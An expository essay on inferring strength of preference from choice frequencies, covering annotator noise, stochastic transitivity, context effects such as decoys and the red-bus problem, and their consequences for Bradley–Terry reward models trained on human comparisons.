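Limited attention is one likely cause of inconsistency. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) starts from a model in which people weigh the benefit of choosing well against the effort of gathering information. Apart from a term for the person's default tendency, the log-odds equal the difference in payoff divided by the effort per unit of information, so that effort plays the role of *k*. An annotator who finds fact-checking laborious may choose a sound answer and a subtly false one equally often, even if the difference would matter a great deal to them once they noticed it. Inattention also makes each choice less informative, and when attention is low, halving it roughly quadruples the number of comparisons needed to find out which answer a person prefers.

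Fiebig and colleagues suggest, as a preliminary hypothesis, that complex choices bring out differences in noise. They found that the noise multiplier alone accounted for a much larger share of the improvement in fit for medical tests and mobile phones than for pizzas, holidays and charge cards. People may also learn or tire during a survey, so *Exploring the importance of controlling heteroskedasticity and heterogeneity in health valuation*, a Dutch study, lets noise depend on the type of question and its place in the sequence. It cites a review in which most published analyses of differences in health preferences had no such control.

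Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, used 42,306 comparisons from PRISM, a data set of AI feedback from 1,500 people in 75 countries. They estimated one reward function for everyone and a multiplier, which they call rationality, that depends on a person's characteristics, including expertise and understanding. Being somewhat familiar with language models raised the multiplier by 0.203 relative to the baseline group, while being unsure whether one had used them lowered it by 0.079. Fluent English raised it by only 0.009, and being aged 55 to 64 raised it by 0.283.

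The effect of familiarity fits the idea that expertise reduces noise. The effect of age is harder to interpret because older people may be more careful, but they may also have stronger preferences or tastes closer to the shared reward function. Hess and Train raise the same objection to models in which noise depends on demographics, since the estimates also reflect any differences in taste that go with those demographics.

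### An anchor worth the same to everyone

One remedy is to compare people's choices about something they all value equally. Suppose a free dessert is worth 2 units to both flatmates. Ann chooses curry with dessert over curry alone 88% of the time (log-odds of 2), and Ben does so 55% of the time (log-odds of 0.2). Ben's *k* must then be ten times Ann's, provided each person's noise is the same here as in other choices. But if dessert is worth only 0.2 units to Ben, the same 55% could come from a *k* of 1, equal to Ann's. The estimate therefore depends on the assumption that both value dessert equally, which cannot be tested from choices alone.

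Some reward models use absolute judgements as anchors. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) proves that comparisons alone cannot determine the common scale of rewards and noise, and adds information on whether an answer exceeds fixed thresholds. Two thresholds are enough. For example, if the thresholds are 0 and 1, the noise is normal, and an answer exceeds the higher threshold half the time, its average utility is 1. The standard deviation of the noise is then 1 if the answer exceeds the lower threshold 84% of the time, and 2 if it does so 69% of the time. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) similarly uses the labels "good", "normal" and "bad" to tie scores to an absolute scale.

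Comparing people in this way assumes that "good" marks the same level of utility for everyone, which evidence from ratings makes doubtful. In *PEBS*, Raj (2026) fitted a separate line for each of 1,394 people from PRISM to convert a shared reward model's scores into that person's ratings from 0 to 100. This reduced the typical prediction error to 23.3 points, from 25.5 with one line for everyone. Most of the gain came from differences in people's baselines, and less came from differences in slope. Demographics could not replace the individual lines, because only gender, out of six characteristics, had a statistically reliable effect, and it explained under 2% of the variation in baselines.

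Raj attributes differences in slope to how people use the rating scale. But a person with a steep slope may also feel more strongly about the answers, so strength of preference is hard to isolate in ratings too.

### Money as the unit

Money seems a more promising anchor because people can trade it against almost anything. An observer could raise the price of curry until Ben chooses it half the time. If this happens when curry costs £4 more than pasta, curry is worth £4 more to him than pasta. His *k* doesn't affect this figure, because noise that favours neither dish doesn't change the price difference at which he is indifferent.

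Willingness to pay can be used to compare intensity between people only if a pound is worth the same to each of them. If Ann is poor and would pay £2 for curry, she may want it more than Ben, who would pay £4, because giving up £2 is harder for her than giving up £4 is for him. Willingness to pay therefore removes the noise but introduces differences in wealth. Hess and Train also point out that, contrary to what some believe, noise still differs between people in models estimated directly in money. Expressing utility in pounds fixes the weight on price at one, but the noise is then also in pounds and still varies from person to person.

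### Models of annotator reliability

AI developers often cannot use prices, so many researchers estimate each annotator's reliability from the comparisons themselves. The usual model is

log-odds for annotator *i* = *aᵢ* × [*r*(*x*) − *r*(*y*)],

where *r* is a reward function shared by everyone and *aᵢ* is the annotator's reliability. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) interprets this number as commitment, from 0 for someone who answers at random to 1 for someone fully committed. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) describes models that also allow negative values, for annotators who systematically report the opposite of the shared ranking. Reversing the sign of every reliability and every reward leaves the predictions unchanged, so someone must also decide which annotators to believe.

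Here the assumption that everyone has identical utilities replaces the missing information. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) instead assumes that annotators have different utilities but the same amount of noise. Suppose Ann prefers one answer to another 88% of the time and Ben does so 73% of the time, which gives log-odds of 2 and 1. The data fit both assumptions perfectly, because Ben could care as much as Ann and be twice as noisy, or be equally noisy and care half as much.

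Assuming that annotators share the same utilities is reasonable when they are looking for factual errors, but risky in matters of taste. If 70 annotators prefer detailed answers and 30 prefer short ones, a shared reward function will tend to favour detail. The 30 will seem unreliable or even hostile, however carefully they chose. *E³mo-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for understanding emotion, estimates each annotator's reliability and rightly warns that these estimates depend on the model and are not an independent measure of accuracy.

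Xing proves a more general limit. Any proposed rewards can reproduce every choice frequency exactly if the levels of attention and default tendencies are chosen to fit. Without further assumptions, more comparisons or a larger neural network cannot determine which rewards are correct.

Distinguishing inconsistency from weak preference requires information from outside the choices. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) sets the assumed noise for each comparison according to how reliable the feedback is expected to be, so the method works only as well as those expectations. Hess and Rose recommend linking noise to measurable characteristics or to separate data, such as how engaged people are with a survey, though they warn that these may also reflect things other than noise.

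Questions with known answers also provide evidence of how careless an annotator is. An annotator who often misses obvious factual errors is probably careless, and this evidence doesn't depend on their tastes. Applying it to questions with no correct answer requires assuming that they are equally careless on those. Someone who catches every factual error may still waver between two poems, either because they like both equally or because poems are hard to compare.

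## Testing whether choice frequencies follow utility differences

To infer utility differences from one person's choice frequencies, an observer has to assume that the noise is the same size for every pair of options. The observer can test this assumption using the choices themselves, unlike the assumptions needed to compare people, because it restricts how often the person can choose *a* over *c*, given how often they choose *a* over *b* and *b* over *c*.

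### Conditions on three pairs

Suppose someone chooses *a* over *b* 70% of the time, and *b* over *c* 70% of the time. A person with a fixed ranking and no noise would choose *a* over *c* every time. For people whose choices vary, psychologists and economists have proposed three looser conditions: weak, moderate and strong stochastic transitivity. All three apply when the first two frequencies are at least 50%. The table shows what each condition implies for this person, and for someone whose first two frequencies are 60% and 80%. The last row gives the Bradley–Terry model's prediction.

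| Condition | Required frequency of *a* over *c* | After 70% and 70% | After 60% and 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak transitivity | At least half | At least 50% | At least 50% |
| Moderate transitivity | Above the smaller of the other two, unless all three are equal | At least 70% | More than 60% |
| Strong transitivity | At least the larger of the other two | At least 70% | At least 80% |
| Bradley–Terry | Log-odds equal to the sum of the other two | Exactly 84.5% | Exactly 85.7% |

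The Bradley–Terry figure of 84.5% comes from multiplying odds of 7 to 3 by themselves, which gives 49 to 9. In log-odds, this means adding 0.85 and 0.85 to get 1.69, so going round the loop from *a* to *b* to *c* and back to *a* gives 0.85 + 0.85 − 1.69 = 0 (up to rounding). Xing proves that Bradley–Terry scores can reproduce a set of choice frequencies exactly if and only if the log-odds sum to zero around every loop, which is called the cycle condition.

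Luce found an equivalent condition, which *Moderate Utility* (He and Natenzon, 2023) describes in terms of circular choices. A person who chooses once from each pair might pick *a* over *b*, *b* over *c* and *c* over *a*, or make the opposite choice from every pair. Under the Bradley–Terry model, these two patterns are equally likely, and in this example each has a probability of 7.6%.

Strong transitivity is much less demanding than the cycle condition, but it applies to a much larger class of models. The argument in *Extending the Bounds of Rationality* (Rieskamp, Busemeyer and Mellers, 2006) assumes that each option has one utility, and that the chance of choosing an option rises with its own utility and falls with the other option's. Since *c* has a lower utility than *b*, the person must choose *a* over *c* at least as often as *a* over *b*. Since *a* has a higher utility than *b*, they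 must also choose *a* over *c* at least as often as *b* over *c*. This holds whatever the shape of the noise, so a violation of strong transitivity rules out every model in which choice frequencies depend only on utility differences.

Passing the test proves less. Ryan's constructed chooser, whose frequencies violate the quadruple condition, satisfies strong transitivity.

### Similar options are easier to compare

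The Paris and Rome example is also a counterexample to strong transitivity. Under that condition, a traveller who chooses Paris plus a dollar over Paris alone 99% of the time, but splits evenly between Paris and Rome, must choose Paris plus a dollar over Rome at least 99% of the time. A rate of 51% is more believable, and it satisfies moderate transitivity, which only requires more than 50%.

He and Natenzon trace the argument to the economist Nicholas Georgescu-Roegen, who made it about bundles of goods in 1958.

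A 1969 experiment by Amos Tversky and Edward Russo shows the effect of similarity in a task with a correct answer. As He and Natenzon describe it, prison inmates in Michigan saw many pairs of rectangles and picked the larger one in each. One rectangle was slightly larger than two others, which had equal areas. The inmates picked it 85% of the time against the rectangle with a similar shape, but only 67% of the time against the one with a different shape. They split evenly between the two equal rectangles. Strong transitivity would have required at least 85% in the second comparison too. Converting the two frequencies to log-odds gives 1.73 and 0.71, which would suggest that one difference in area was more than twice the other, although the two differences were equal.

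Preferences have no correct answers to check against, but choices involving small amounts of money come close to having them. Rieskamp and colleagues describe an experiment by Jerome Busemeyer in which participants chose between a sure amount and one of two gambles. Both gambles averaged zero, but one had a standard deviation of 5 cents and the other 50 cents. When the alternative was a sure loss of 1 cent, participants took the low-risk gamble 75% of the time and the high-risk gamble 56% of the time, which suggests that they preferred the low-risk gamble. But when the alternative was a sure gain of 1 cent, they took the low-risk gamble only 30% of the time and the high-risk gamble 50% of the time, which suggests the opposite. Giving each gamble a single utility cannot explain both results. A natural explanation is that a difference of a cent is easy to detect when a gamble varies little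 and hard to detect when it varies a lot.

In a later study that He and Natenzon also discuss, Alireza Soltani, Benedetto De Martino and Colin Camerer adjusted two lotteries for each of 21 students until the student was about equally likely to choose either. They then introduced a third lottery that was clearly better than the safer of the two. The students chose it over the safer lottery 95% of the time, but over the riskier one only 78% of the time. Because the lotteries were adjusted for each student, this gap is harder to attribute to some students liking risk more than others.

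Barbara Mellers and Karen Biagini offered a different explanation for such results in 1994. Their argument, as Rieskamp and colleagues present it, is that similarity in one respect makes people pay more attention to differences in another. The example uses three gambles with nearly the same average payoff:

- Gamble A gives a 29% chance of $3.
- Gamble B gives a 5% chance of $17.50.
- Gamble C gives a 9% chance of $9.70.

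People favoured A over B with a frequency of 59% and B over C with 72%, so strong transitivity requires at least 72% for A over C, but the figure was 51%. B and C have similar chances of winning, so B's larger prize stands out when people compare them. Rieskamp and colleagues converted these percentages from participants' ratings of how strongly they preferred one gamble, so they are not raw choice frequencies. The pattern appeared with and without real payoffs.

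In Mellers and Biagini's model, the weight on the prize depends on how similar the probabilities are, so a gamble's value changes with the gamble it is compared with. If they are right, noise is not the only problem, because there is no fixed utility difference for choice frequencies to measure.

Violations of strong transitivity are common. Rieskamp and colleagues cite experiments that found violations in 25% of triplets of money gambles, 26% of triplets of gambles for cigarettes, and 46% of triplets when people chose which celebrity they would like to talk to for an hour. Some of these will be due to chance, since an observed frequency can easily fall a few points below the required one. But chance would not explain why violations tend to occur when the options in one pair are easier to compare than those in another.

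### Circular choices and changing rankings

Even weak transitivity can fail, and then a person's majority choices no longer form a ranking. Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, designed an experiment to produce such failures. It used five gambles, ranging from a 7 in 24 chance of $5.00 to an 11 in 24 chance of $4.00. From each gamble to the next, the prize fell by 25 cents and the chance of winning rose by 1 in 24. Participants saw the chances only as the shaded part of a disc, so neighbouring gambles looked about equally likely to win. Tversky expected people to choose the larger prize when two gambles were neighbours and the better chance when they were far apart.

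Eighteen Harvard students took part in a preliminary session, and Tversky invited back the eight who showed signs of this pattern. Over five weekly sessions, each chose 20 times from every pair. Six of the eight violated weak transitivity, five significantly according to Tversky's test. For example, the first participant picked the gamble with the larger prize in 75% to 85% of choices between neighbouring gambles, but picked the $4.00 gamble over the $5.00 gamble 85% of the time.

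A Bradley–Terry model would badly misrepresent this participant. The five gambles won 41, 43, 37, 39 and 40 of their 80 comparisons each, so their fitted scores would be almost equal. The model would predict no split more lopsided than about 56% to 44%, although several actual splits were 80% to 20% or more. When consistent choices run in a circle, they cancel out in the scores and look like indifference.

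In *Transitivity of Preferences*, Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011) dispute that these results show circular preferences. In their example, an adviser meets a student three times a week. The adviser picks the alumni centre over the library 20 times in 30, and she picks the library over the coffee shop and the coffee shop over the alumni centre equally often. She teaches in a different building on each of the three days and always picks the nearer meeting place. Her ranking is therefore consistent within each day but changes from day to day, which makes her choices look irrational when they are combined.

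Their model generalises this example. A person always chooses according to a transitive ranking, without error, but the ranking may differ from one occasion to the next. In the example of *a*, *b* and *c*, *a* ranks above *b* 70% of the time and *b* ranks above *c* 70% of the time. Both must be true at least 40% of the time, and whenever both are true, *a* ranks above *c*. So the person must choose *a* over *c* at least 40% of the time. In general,

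*P*(*a*, *b*) + *P*(*b*, *c*) − *P*(*a*, *c*) ≤ 1.

This permits some violations of weak transitivity but can also be stricter. If the first two frequencies are 90%, the third must be at least 80%, whereas weak transitivity requires only 50%.

Regenwetter and colleagues found that only one of Tversky's eight participants departed significantly from this model. They also reanalysed 107 data sets that pooled choices across people and found four significant violations, about as many as chance would produce. They then ran a new experiment with 18 unscreened students. Each student chose 20 times from every pair in three sets of gambles: an updated version of Tversky's, a set with equal average payoffs, and a set with prizes such as film rentals and coffee. Only two of the 54 data sets violated the model significantly, and both came from the same student. In simulations, the test detected 77% of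 randomly generated alternatives, so the good fit is unlikely to be due to a weak test.

Tversky's original analysis also relied on the usual significance test, which does not apply when a hypothesis consists of inequalities. Geoffrey Iverson and Jean-Claude Falmagne showed in 1985 that only one of the violations was significant after a correction. A later Bayesian analysis supported Tversky's conclusion, but Regenwetter and colleagues object that it ignored the possibility that rankings change.

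If the model is correct, a frequency may show only how often *a* ranks above *b*, as in Batley's example. The adviser's choices would be the same whether the nearer meeting place were ten metres or a kilometre closer. But the good fit doesn't rule out intensity. The Bradley–Terry model is also a model of changing rankings, because each random draw of momentary values puts the options in some order. Its prediction of 84.5% is well inside the permitted range of 40% to 100%. Data that satisfy the inequality can therefore come from noisy perception of stable utilities or from tastes that really change.

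The same arithmetic applies when the rankings belong to different people. Si (2026), in *Is Complexity the Problem?*, discusses an experiment on snacks in which participants as a group chose KitKat over M&M's 84% of the time, M&M's over fruit snacks 58% of the time, and KitKat over fruit snacks 61% of the time. Strong transitivity requires at least 84% for the last pair. It might seem that chocolate and fruit are hard to compare, but a population of people who never waver would produce the same figures:

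| Fixed ranking | Share of people |
|---|---|
| KitKat, M&M's, fruit | 58% |
| Fruit, KitKat, M&M's | 23% |
| Fruit, M&M's, KitKat | 16% |
| KitKat, fruit, M&M's | 3% |

Si developed a test that allows for such differences and applied it to the snack experiment and to one on judging which images look alike. In both, differences between people alone explained the violations better than differences in how hard pairs are to compare alone. This is a good reason to distrust violations in pooled data, but differences between people can't explain every pattern. For example, frequencies of 90%, 90% and 60% could come from one person who finds the last pair hard to compare, but not from any mixture of people who find all pairs equally easy.

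### Dividing the utility difference by a distance

Since strong transitivity often fails and moderate transitivity usually holds, one response is to build varying difficulty into the model. He and Natenzon study a formula that the psychologist Henry Halff proposed in 1976, the moderate utility model:

*P*(*x*, *y*) = *F*([*u*(*x*) − *u*(*y*)] / *d*(*x*, *y*)).

Here *F* is an increasing function, and the distance *d*(*x*, *y*) measures how different the two options are. This distance replaces the noise scale *k*, so each pair can have its own amount of noise. The two trips to Paris are very similar, so even a dollar is large relative to the distance between them. Rome is far from both, so a dollar hardly affects the choice between Rome and either Paris trip.

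As on a map, the direct distance from *a* to *c* must be no longer than the route through *b*. Suppose *a* is better than *b* by 2 units, *b* is better than *c* by 1 unit, and both distances are 1, so the ratios are 2 and 1. The difference between *a* and *c* is 3 units and their distance is at most 2, so their ratio is at least 1.5, which is more than the smaller of the other two. The same reasoning works for any numbers, so the model implies moderate transitivity. He and Natenzon also prove the converse, that any set of choice frequencies that satisfies moderate transitivity fits the model.

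This flexibility makes intensity harder to measure. The person with frequencies of 70%, 70% and 84.5% satisfies the cycle condition perfectly. If all distances are 1, the steps from *c* to *b* and from *b* to *a* could be 1 unit each, and the three ratios of utility difference to distance are 1, 1 and 2. But if the step from *b* to *a* is 2 units, and the distances are 2 between *a* and *b*, 1 between *b* and *c*, and 1.5 between *a* and *c*, the ratios are still 1, 1 and 2. Every choice frequency is the same in both cases, so an observer can't tell whether the two steps are equal or one is twice as large as the other.

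We can still infer from choice frequencies that the option a person chooses more than half the time has the higher utility. Violations of strong transitivity also show which pairs are closer together. For example, the inmates' answers imply that the larger rectangle is closer to the one with a similar shape. He and Natenzon call the whole ratio "strength of preference", but it mixes how much someone wants an option with how easily they can compare it with the alternative, so by their definition the traveller has a very strong preference for the extra dollar.

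To recover utility differences, an observer needs to know the distances from some other source. In *Similarity and Comparison Complexity*, Shubatt and Yang (2024) calculate how difficult a comparison is from the features of the options. In their theory, a comparison is easier when the options share features or when one comes close to being better in every respect. This approach is promising because their measures predict errors and inconsistency in experiments. But the approach works only where the relevant features are known, as with the prizes and probabilities of a lottery. It would be much harder to apply to a comparison of two essays.

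Choice probabilities are also hard to estimate from sparse data. *Stochastically Transitive Models for Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) proves that assuming strong transitivity makes it possible to estimate them with an error that shrinks as the number of options grows, but that assuming only moderate or weak transitivity does not. However, experiments contradict strong transitivity more often than the two weaker forms.

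### Attention that varies between pairs

The same problem affects the comparisons used to train AI systems. In Xing's model of limited attention, the annotator's attention multiplies each difference in reward. If attention is the same for every pair and the annotator has no default tendency, the log-odds still sum to zero around every loop, and the Bradley–Terry scores are the true rewards on a different scale.

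If attention varies between pairs, the log-odds generally no longer sum to zero, and the fitted scores can rank the options in the wrong order. Xing constructs an example with three answers, A, B and C, whose true rewards are 2, 1 and 0. The table shows one version of this example, with 100 comparisons of each pair.

| Pair | True difference | Attention | Log-odds | Choices of the better answer |
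|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 60 |
| A and C | 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 60 |
| B and C | 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 88 |

The better answer wins a majority in every pair. But A wins 120 comparisons in total and B wins 128, because B's advantage over C is easy to see. Bradley–Terry scores have to match the total number of wins, so B gets a score of 1.10 and A gets 0.99, with C at zero. An AI system that learned from these scores would prefer the second-best answer. More comparisons in the same proportions would not correct the ranking, but counting which answer wins each pair would.

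This could happen when an answer's main flaw is hard to spot. If A is accurate, B contains a subtle error and C is obviously incoherent, annotators will reliably choose B over C, but B will lose few votes to A because of its error. For the example to work, annotators must also pay less attention when comparing A with C than when comparing B with C, perhaps because technical detail hides A's accuracy.

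The cycle condition can hold even if the scores do not measure true rewards. Suppose annotators tend to favour familiar formats, which adds a fixed bonus to the log-odds of each answer in a familiar format. The log-odds still sum to zero around every loop, and the bonus becomes part of the scores. Even without such tendencies, if attention can differ for every pair, any rewards that agree with the majority choices could have produced the choice frequencies, so the frequencies again determine only a ranking.

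Xing tested the cycle condition on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two language models. After removing ties and pairs of models with fewer than 100 votes, the data contained 15,001 votes on 74 pairs. The best-fitting scores left 4.2% of the variation in log-odds unexplained. In simulations where the Bradley–Terry model was exactly right, sampling error left an average of 2.5% unexplained, and a share as high as 4.2% was rare (*p* = 0.008). The violation is therefore probably real but small, and one score per language model describes most of the pattern in these votes.

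The excess was largest for coding questions, where answers take more effort to judge. This fits the theory of limited attention, but the votes come from many people asking different questions, and Xing acknowledges that pooling them could produce the same loops.

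## How the other options on offer change inferred intensity

Shoppers and voters usually choose from more than two options, as do some people who train AI systems. An observer can still infer how strongly they prefer *x* to *y* if the other options don't affect the relative odds of choosing *x* and *y*. This condition is called independence from irrelevant alternatives.

Luce's formula implies it. The probability of choosing *x* is its strength, exp(*u*(*x*)/*k*), divided by *T*, the total strength of everything on the menu. Since *T* is the same for every option, it cancels when we divide one probability by another:

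*P*(*x* from menu) / *P*(*y* from menu) = [exp(*u*(*x*)/*k*) / *T*] / [exp(*u*(*y*)/*k*) / *T*] = exp([*u*(*x*) − *u*(*y*)]/*k*).

The logarithm of this ratio is the utility difference divided by *k*, just as for a pair. A new option increases *T*, which lowers both probabilities in the same proportion and leaves their ratio unchanged. If the formula is right, every menu containing *x* and *y* gives the same estimate.

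### The red bus and the blue bus

Suppose a commuter drives on half of mornings and takes a red bus on the other half. The log-odds of car over red bus are zero. The bus company then adds a blue bus with the same route, timetable and fare. The commuter doesn't care about colour, so they still drive half the time and now take each bus on a quarter of mornings. They now choose the car twice as often as the red bus, so the log-odds rise to 0.69. An observer using Luce's formula would infer a preference for the car, although the commuter likes the car and the red bus as much as before.

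If a commuter drove every other day and otherwise chose evenly among buses in a hundred colours, the log-odds of the car over any one bus would be 4.6. That is about the same as for someone who picks one option over another 99 times in 100, even though the commuter takes a bus as often as the car.

The formula fails here because it assumes a separate random draw for each option. But whatever makes one bus attractive on a particular morning, such as a shortage of parking, makes the other attractive too. If the draws were separate, the blue bus would have its own chance of beating the car, and each option would be chosen on a third of mornings.

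### Similarity, attraction and compromise

The buses illustrate the similarity effect, in which a new option takes a disproportionate share from the options it resembles. In 1972, Amos Tversky proposed a mechanism called elimination by aspects. A person picks one aspect at random, with important aspects more likely to be picked, and drops every option that lacks it. They repeat this until one option is left. If the commuter thinks of privacy first, only the car is left. If they think of avoiding parking fees first, both buses are left, and the commuter has no reason to prefer either one. When the two aspects are equally important, the car's share is 50% and each bus's is 25%.

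Huber, Payne and Puto (1982), in *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives*, credit David Rumelhart and James Greeno with showing the similarity effect in individual choices in 1971. Later evidence is more mixed. In an experiment in *A Range-Normalization Model of Context-Dependent Choice*, people chose one of two options less often when a third option similar to it was added, but the drop was statistically significant in only one of the two positions tested.

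Huber and colleagues were looking for the opposite result. They asked 153 business students to choose among cars, restaurants, beers, lotteries, camera film and television sets, with each option described by two numbers. One question offered a six-pack at $1.80 with a quality rating of 50, another at $2.60 with a rating of 70, and a third at $3.00, also rated 70. The third beer is worse than the second, which costs less and has the same rating, but it is not clearly worse than the first, which has a lower rating. Researchers call such an option a decoy, the option that beats it the target, and the remaining option the competitor.

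Adding a decoy raised the target's share of choices by 9.2 percentage points on average, which is called the attraction effect, even though only about 2% of choices went to the decoys themselves. The target's share rose in 18 of 24 cases. One beer's share rose from 43% to 63% with one decoy but fell to 35% with a decoy placed differently. The effect was much weaker when 93 of the students chose again two weeks later without the decoys. Their targets' share was 56% with a decoy and 53% without one. Huber and colleagues suspected that many students had repeated their earlier answers.

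The attraction effect is a bigger problem for random-utility models than the bus example is. In these models, a person picks the option with the highest momentary value. If the target loses to the competitor on some occasion, it still loses when a decoy is present, so adding a decoy can lower the target's share of choices but never raise it. This property, called regularity, holds however the noise is distributed, as long as the menu doesn't change the values.

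One mechanism Huber and colleagues considered is that a $3.00 beer widens the range of prices, which may make the 80-cent gap between the other two look small. Decoys that widened the range on the target's weaker attribute worked best, adding 13 points, but widening it further added nothing more, so this can't be the whole explanation. Simonson (1989), in *Choice Based on Reasons*, proposed that people who are unsure what they want look for a reason to choose, and that they can justify choosing the target because it is clearly better than the decoy.

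The same idea led Simonson to predict a compromise effect, in which an option gains share when it becomes the middle one, because someone who can't decide which attribute matters more can defend a choice that has some of each. In a study of 372 students, an option's share was on average 17.5 percentage points higher when it was in the middle. A calculator with 16 functions and a 3% risk of needing repair had a 26% share when it was at one end of the range and 48% when it was in the middle.

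Simonson also told some students that their classmates would evaluate their choices. This strengthened the attraction effect by about 17 points, as the theory predicts, but hardly changed the compromise effect (2.6 points). The search for reasons is therefore better supported as an explanation of the attraction effect than of the compromise effect.

These effects can greatly change a fitted utility difference. The table shows one of Simonson's beer questions, with log-odds calculated from the reported shares. The cheaper beer cost $1.90 and had a quality rating of 65, and the more expensive one cost $2.80 and had a rating of 75.

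| Beer added to the menu | Chose cheaper | Chose dearer | Log-odds of dearer over cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | 69% | 0.80 |
| $2.20, quality 65 | 43% | 55% | 0.25 |
| $3.10, quality 75 | 19% | 77% | 1.40 |

Beers that almost nobody bought make the preference for the more expensive beer look more than five times as strong in the last row as in the middle row.

An option can have this influence even when it is unavailable. Simonson asked students to choose between a calculator battery that lasted 12 hours with a 2% risk of corrosion and one that lasted 14 hours with a 4% risk. When the question also described an unavailable 10-hour battery with no risk, 66% chose the 12-hour battery, compared with 40% when it instead described an unavailable 16-hour battery with a 6% risk. The log-odds changed from 0.66 to −0.41, so the inferred preference reversed.

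### When the effects vanish or reverse

Most early demonstrations of the attraction effect described every attribute with a number. In *The Limits of Attraction*, Frederick, Lee and Baskin (2014) ran 38 studies to test whether the effect also occurs when people can see, taste or touch the options.

| How the options appeared | Studies | Significant attraction effects |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers only | 5 | 4 |
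| Numbers with pictures or words | 5 | 2 |
| At least one attribute experienced directly | 27 | 0 |

One study offered a choice between a 73% chance of $197 and a 28% chance of $516, then added a 23% chance of $507 as a decoy. The decoy raised the share choosing the $516 gamble from 14% to 28% when the chances appeared as numbers, but only from 24% to 26% when they appeared as the shaded part of a wheel.

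Sometimes the decoy seemed to make people less likely to choose the option it resembled. People who tasted cherry and grape drinks chose grape 53% of the time, but only 39% of the time when a watered-down grape drink was also offered. This "repulsion effect" just missed statistical significance, and a similar result with photographs of television pictures did not replicate with about 4,000 people. Only one of the 27 studies found a significant repulsion effect.

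In *More Evidence Challenging the Robustness and Usefulness of the Attraction Effect*, Yang and Lynn (2014) reported 91 attempts to produce the attraction effect, of which only 11 succeeded reliably. In *A robust Bayesian test for identifying context effects in multiattribute decision-making*, Katsimpokis, Fontanesi and Rieskamp (2022) found flaws in a common measure of context effects and proposed more robust ones.

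The attraction effect still occurs in some settings, and not only when options are described with numbers. Four experiments in *The attraction effect in perceptual decision-making*, published in 2025, produced it with star shapes. People could easily see that the decoy was worse than the target, but not that it was worse than the competitor. With rectangles, earlier studies had found the effect when the three shapes were in a line, but it did not appear when they formed a triangle. In *Gaze-dependent evidence accumulation predicts multi-alternative risky choice behaviour*, a 2022 study of gambles, clearly inferior decoys shifted people's choices, and extreme options that created a compromise did so less.

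An observer can't correct for context by subtracting a standard amount, because the size of the effect, and sometimes its direction, depends on how the options look and where they are on the page.

### Which menu shows the true difference

A pair of options is also a context, so choices from pairs aren't a neutral measure of preference. They give a sensible answer for the buses, since all three pairs split evenly and the commuter is indeed indifferent. But someone who knows nothing about beer ratings may learn from a third beer, for example, that 65 is not a terrible score, and their choice from three could then be better informed than their choice from two. If the third beer only supplies an excuse, the pair is the better guide. The choice frequencies would be the same in both cases.

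In the camera example from *Deviations of rational choice*, half of one group chose a cheap, basic camera and half a mid-range one. When a second group could also choose an expensive camera, about 25% chose the basic camera, 50% the mid-range one and 25% the expensive one. The log-odds of the mid-range camera over the basic one rose from 0 to 0.69, exactly as for the car over the red bus. We know that 0 is right for the buses because the commuter doesn't care about colour, but nobody has such knowledge about the cameras, so we can't tell whether the larger menu revealed an existing preference for the mid-range camera or created one.

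No menu is generally the right one for measuring how strongly people prefer one option to another. To favor one menu, an observer needs evidence from outside the choices, such as whether people later regret what they bought, or a reason to care about that menu in particular. For example, a shop that will stock exactly two cameras has good reason to study choices between two cameras.

### Pairs, correlated noise and menu-dependent utility

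**Using only pairs** removes the influence of third options on each choice, but it gives no information about how people would choose from a longer menu. The commuter's choices between pairs are consistent with shares of 50%, 25% and 25%, but also with a third each. Even in pairs, similar options are easier to compare than dissimilar ones, so using only pairs does not prevent the violations of strong stochastic transitivity.

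**Correlated noise** lets similar options rise and fall together. In a nested logit model, the researcher sorts options into groups, or nests, and a parameter *λ* between 0 and 1 measures how independent the noise is within a nest. Two equally good buses in one nest have a combined strength of 2^*λ* times that of a single bus. If the car is as good as either bus, its share is

1 / (1 + 2^*λ*).

This is 33% when *λ* is 1, as in Luce's formula, 41% when *λ* is 0.5, and close to 50% when *λ* is close to 0. The model can therefore fit the right shares with equal utilities. Probit models are more flexible because their normally distributed noise can have a separate correlation for every pair of options. Huber and colleagues attribute this extension of Thurstone's model to Jerry Hausman and David Wise in 1978.

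Neither model allows the simple conversion from log-odds to utility differences. Researchers have to specify the nests or estimate the correlations, and with ten options there are 45 correlations. In a probit model, the probability of choosing *x* over *y* depends on the utility difference divided by the standard deviation of the difference in noise. This standard deviation plays the same role as the distance in He and Natenzon's model, so a small utility difference between similar options can again produce the same frequency as a large one between dissimilar options. Because both are random-utility models, they obey regularity and cannot explain the attraction effect.

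**Menu-dependent utility** lets an option's value change with the other options on offer. Simonson fitted a logit model with an extra term for an option's position on the menu. Beating a decoy added 1.17 to an option's fitted utility, which roughly triples its odds, and being in the middle added 0.63, which nearly doubles them. Subtracting these bonuses to find the person's real preference assumes that they are distortions, but someone who buys the middle calculator may value it partly because it is not extreme. If the bonuses stay in, the utility difference between two options depends on the menu. *Multialternative Decision by Sampling* concludes that the three context effects rule out any model that gives each option a single fixed number and makes its chances depend only on those numbers.

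### Reward models trained on lists

Reward models give each answer a single number of this kind. Annotators most often compare two answers, but developers also ask them to pick a favourite from a list or rank the whole list. Ranking five answers takes less time than comparing all ten pairs.

Xu, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *RLHF and IIA*, showed that training on lists of answers can make a reward model give higher scores to the answers annotators like less. They asked two language models whether Oppenheimer won a Nobel Prize. GPT-3.5 tended to answer briefly, and GPT-4 gave more information. Another copy of GPT-4 simulated the annotators and favoured informative answers about 70% of the time. A reward model trained on pairs of answers picked the preferred answer in about 70% of tests. After training on lists with one brief answer and three informative ones, it picked the preferred answer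 less than half the time.

The cause is the same as with the buses. The three informative answers shared 70% of the choices, or about 23% each, while the brief answer got 30%, so Luce's formula gave the brief answer the highest score. Perversely, the more good answers a list contains, the lower each one scores. The annotators were simulated and the published results cover only one question, but the arithmetic would apply to people who behaved in the same way.

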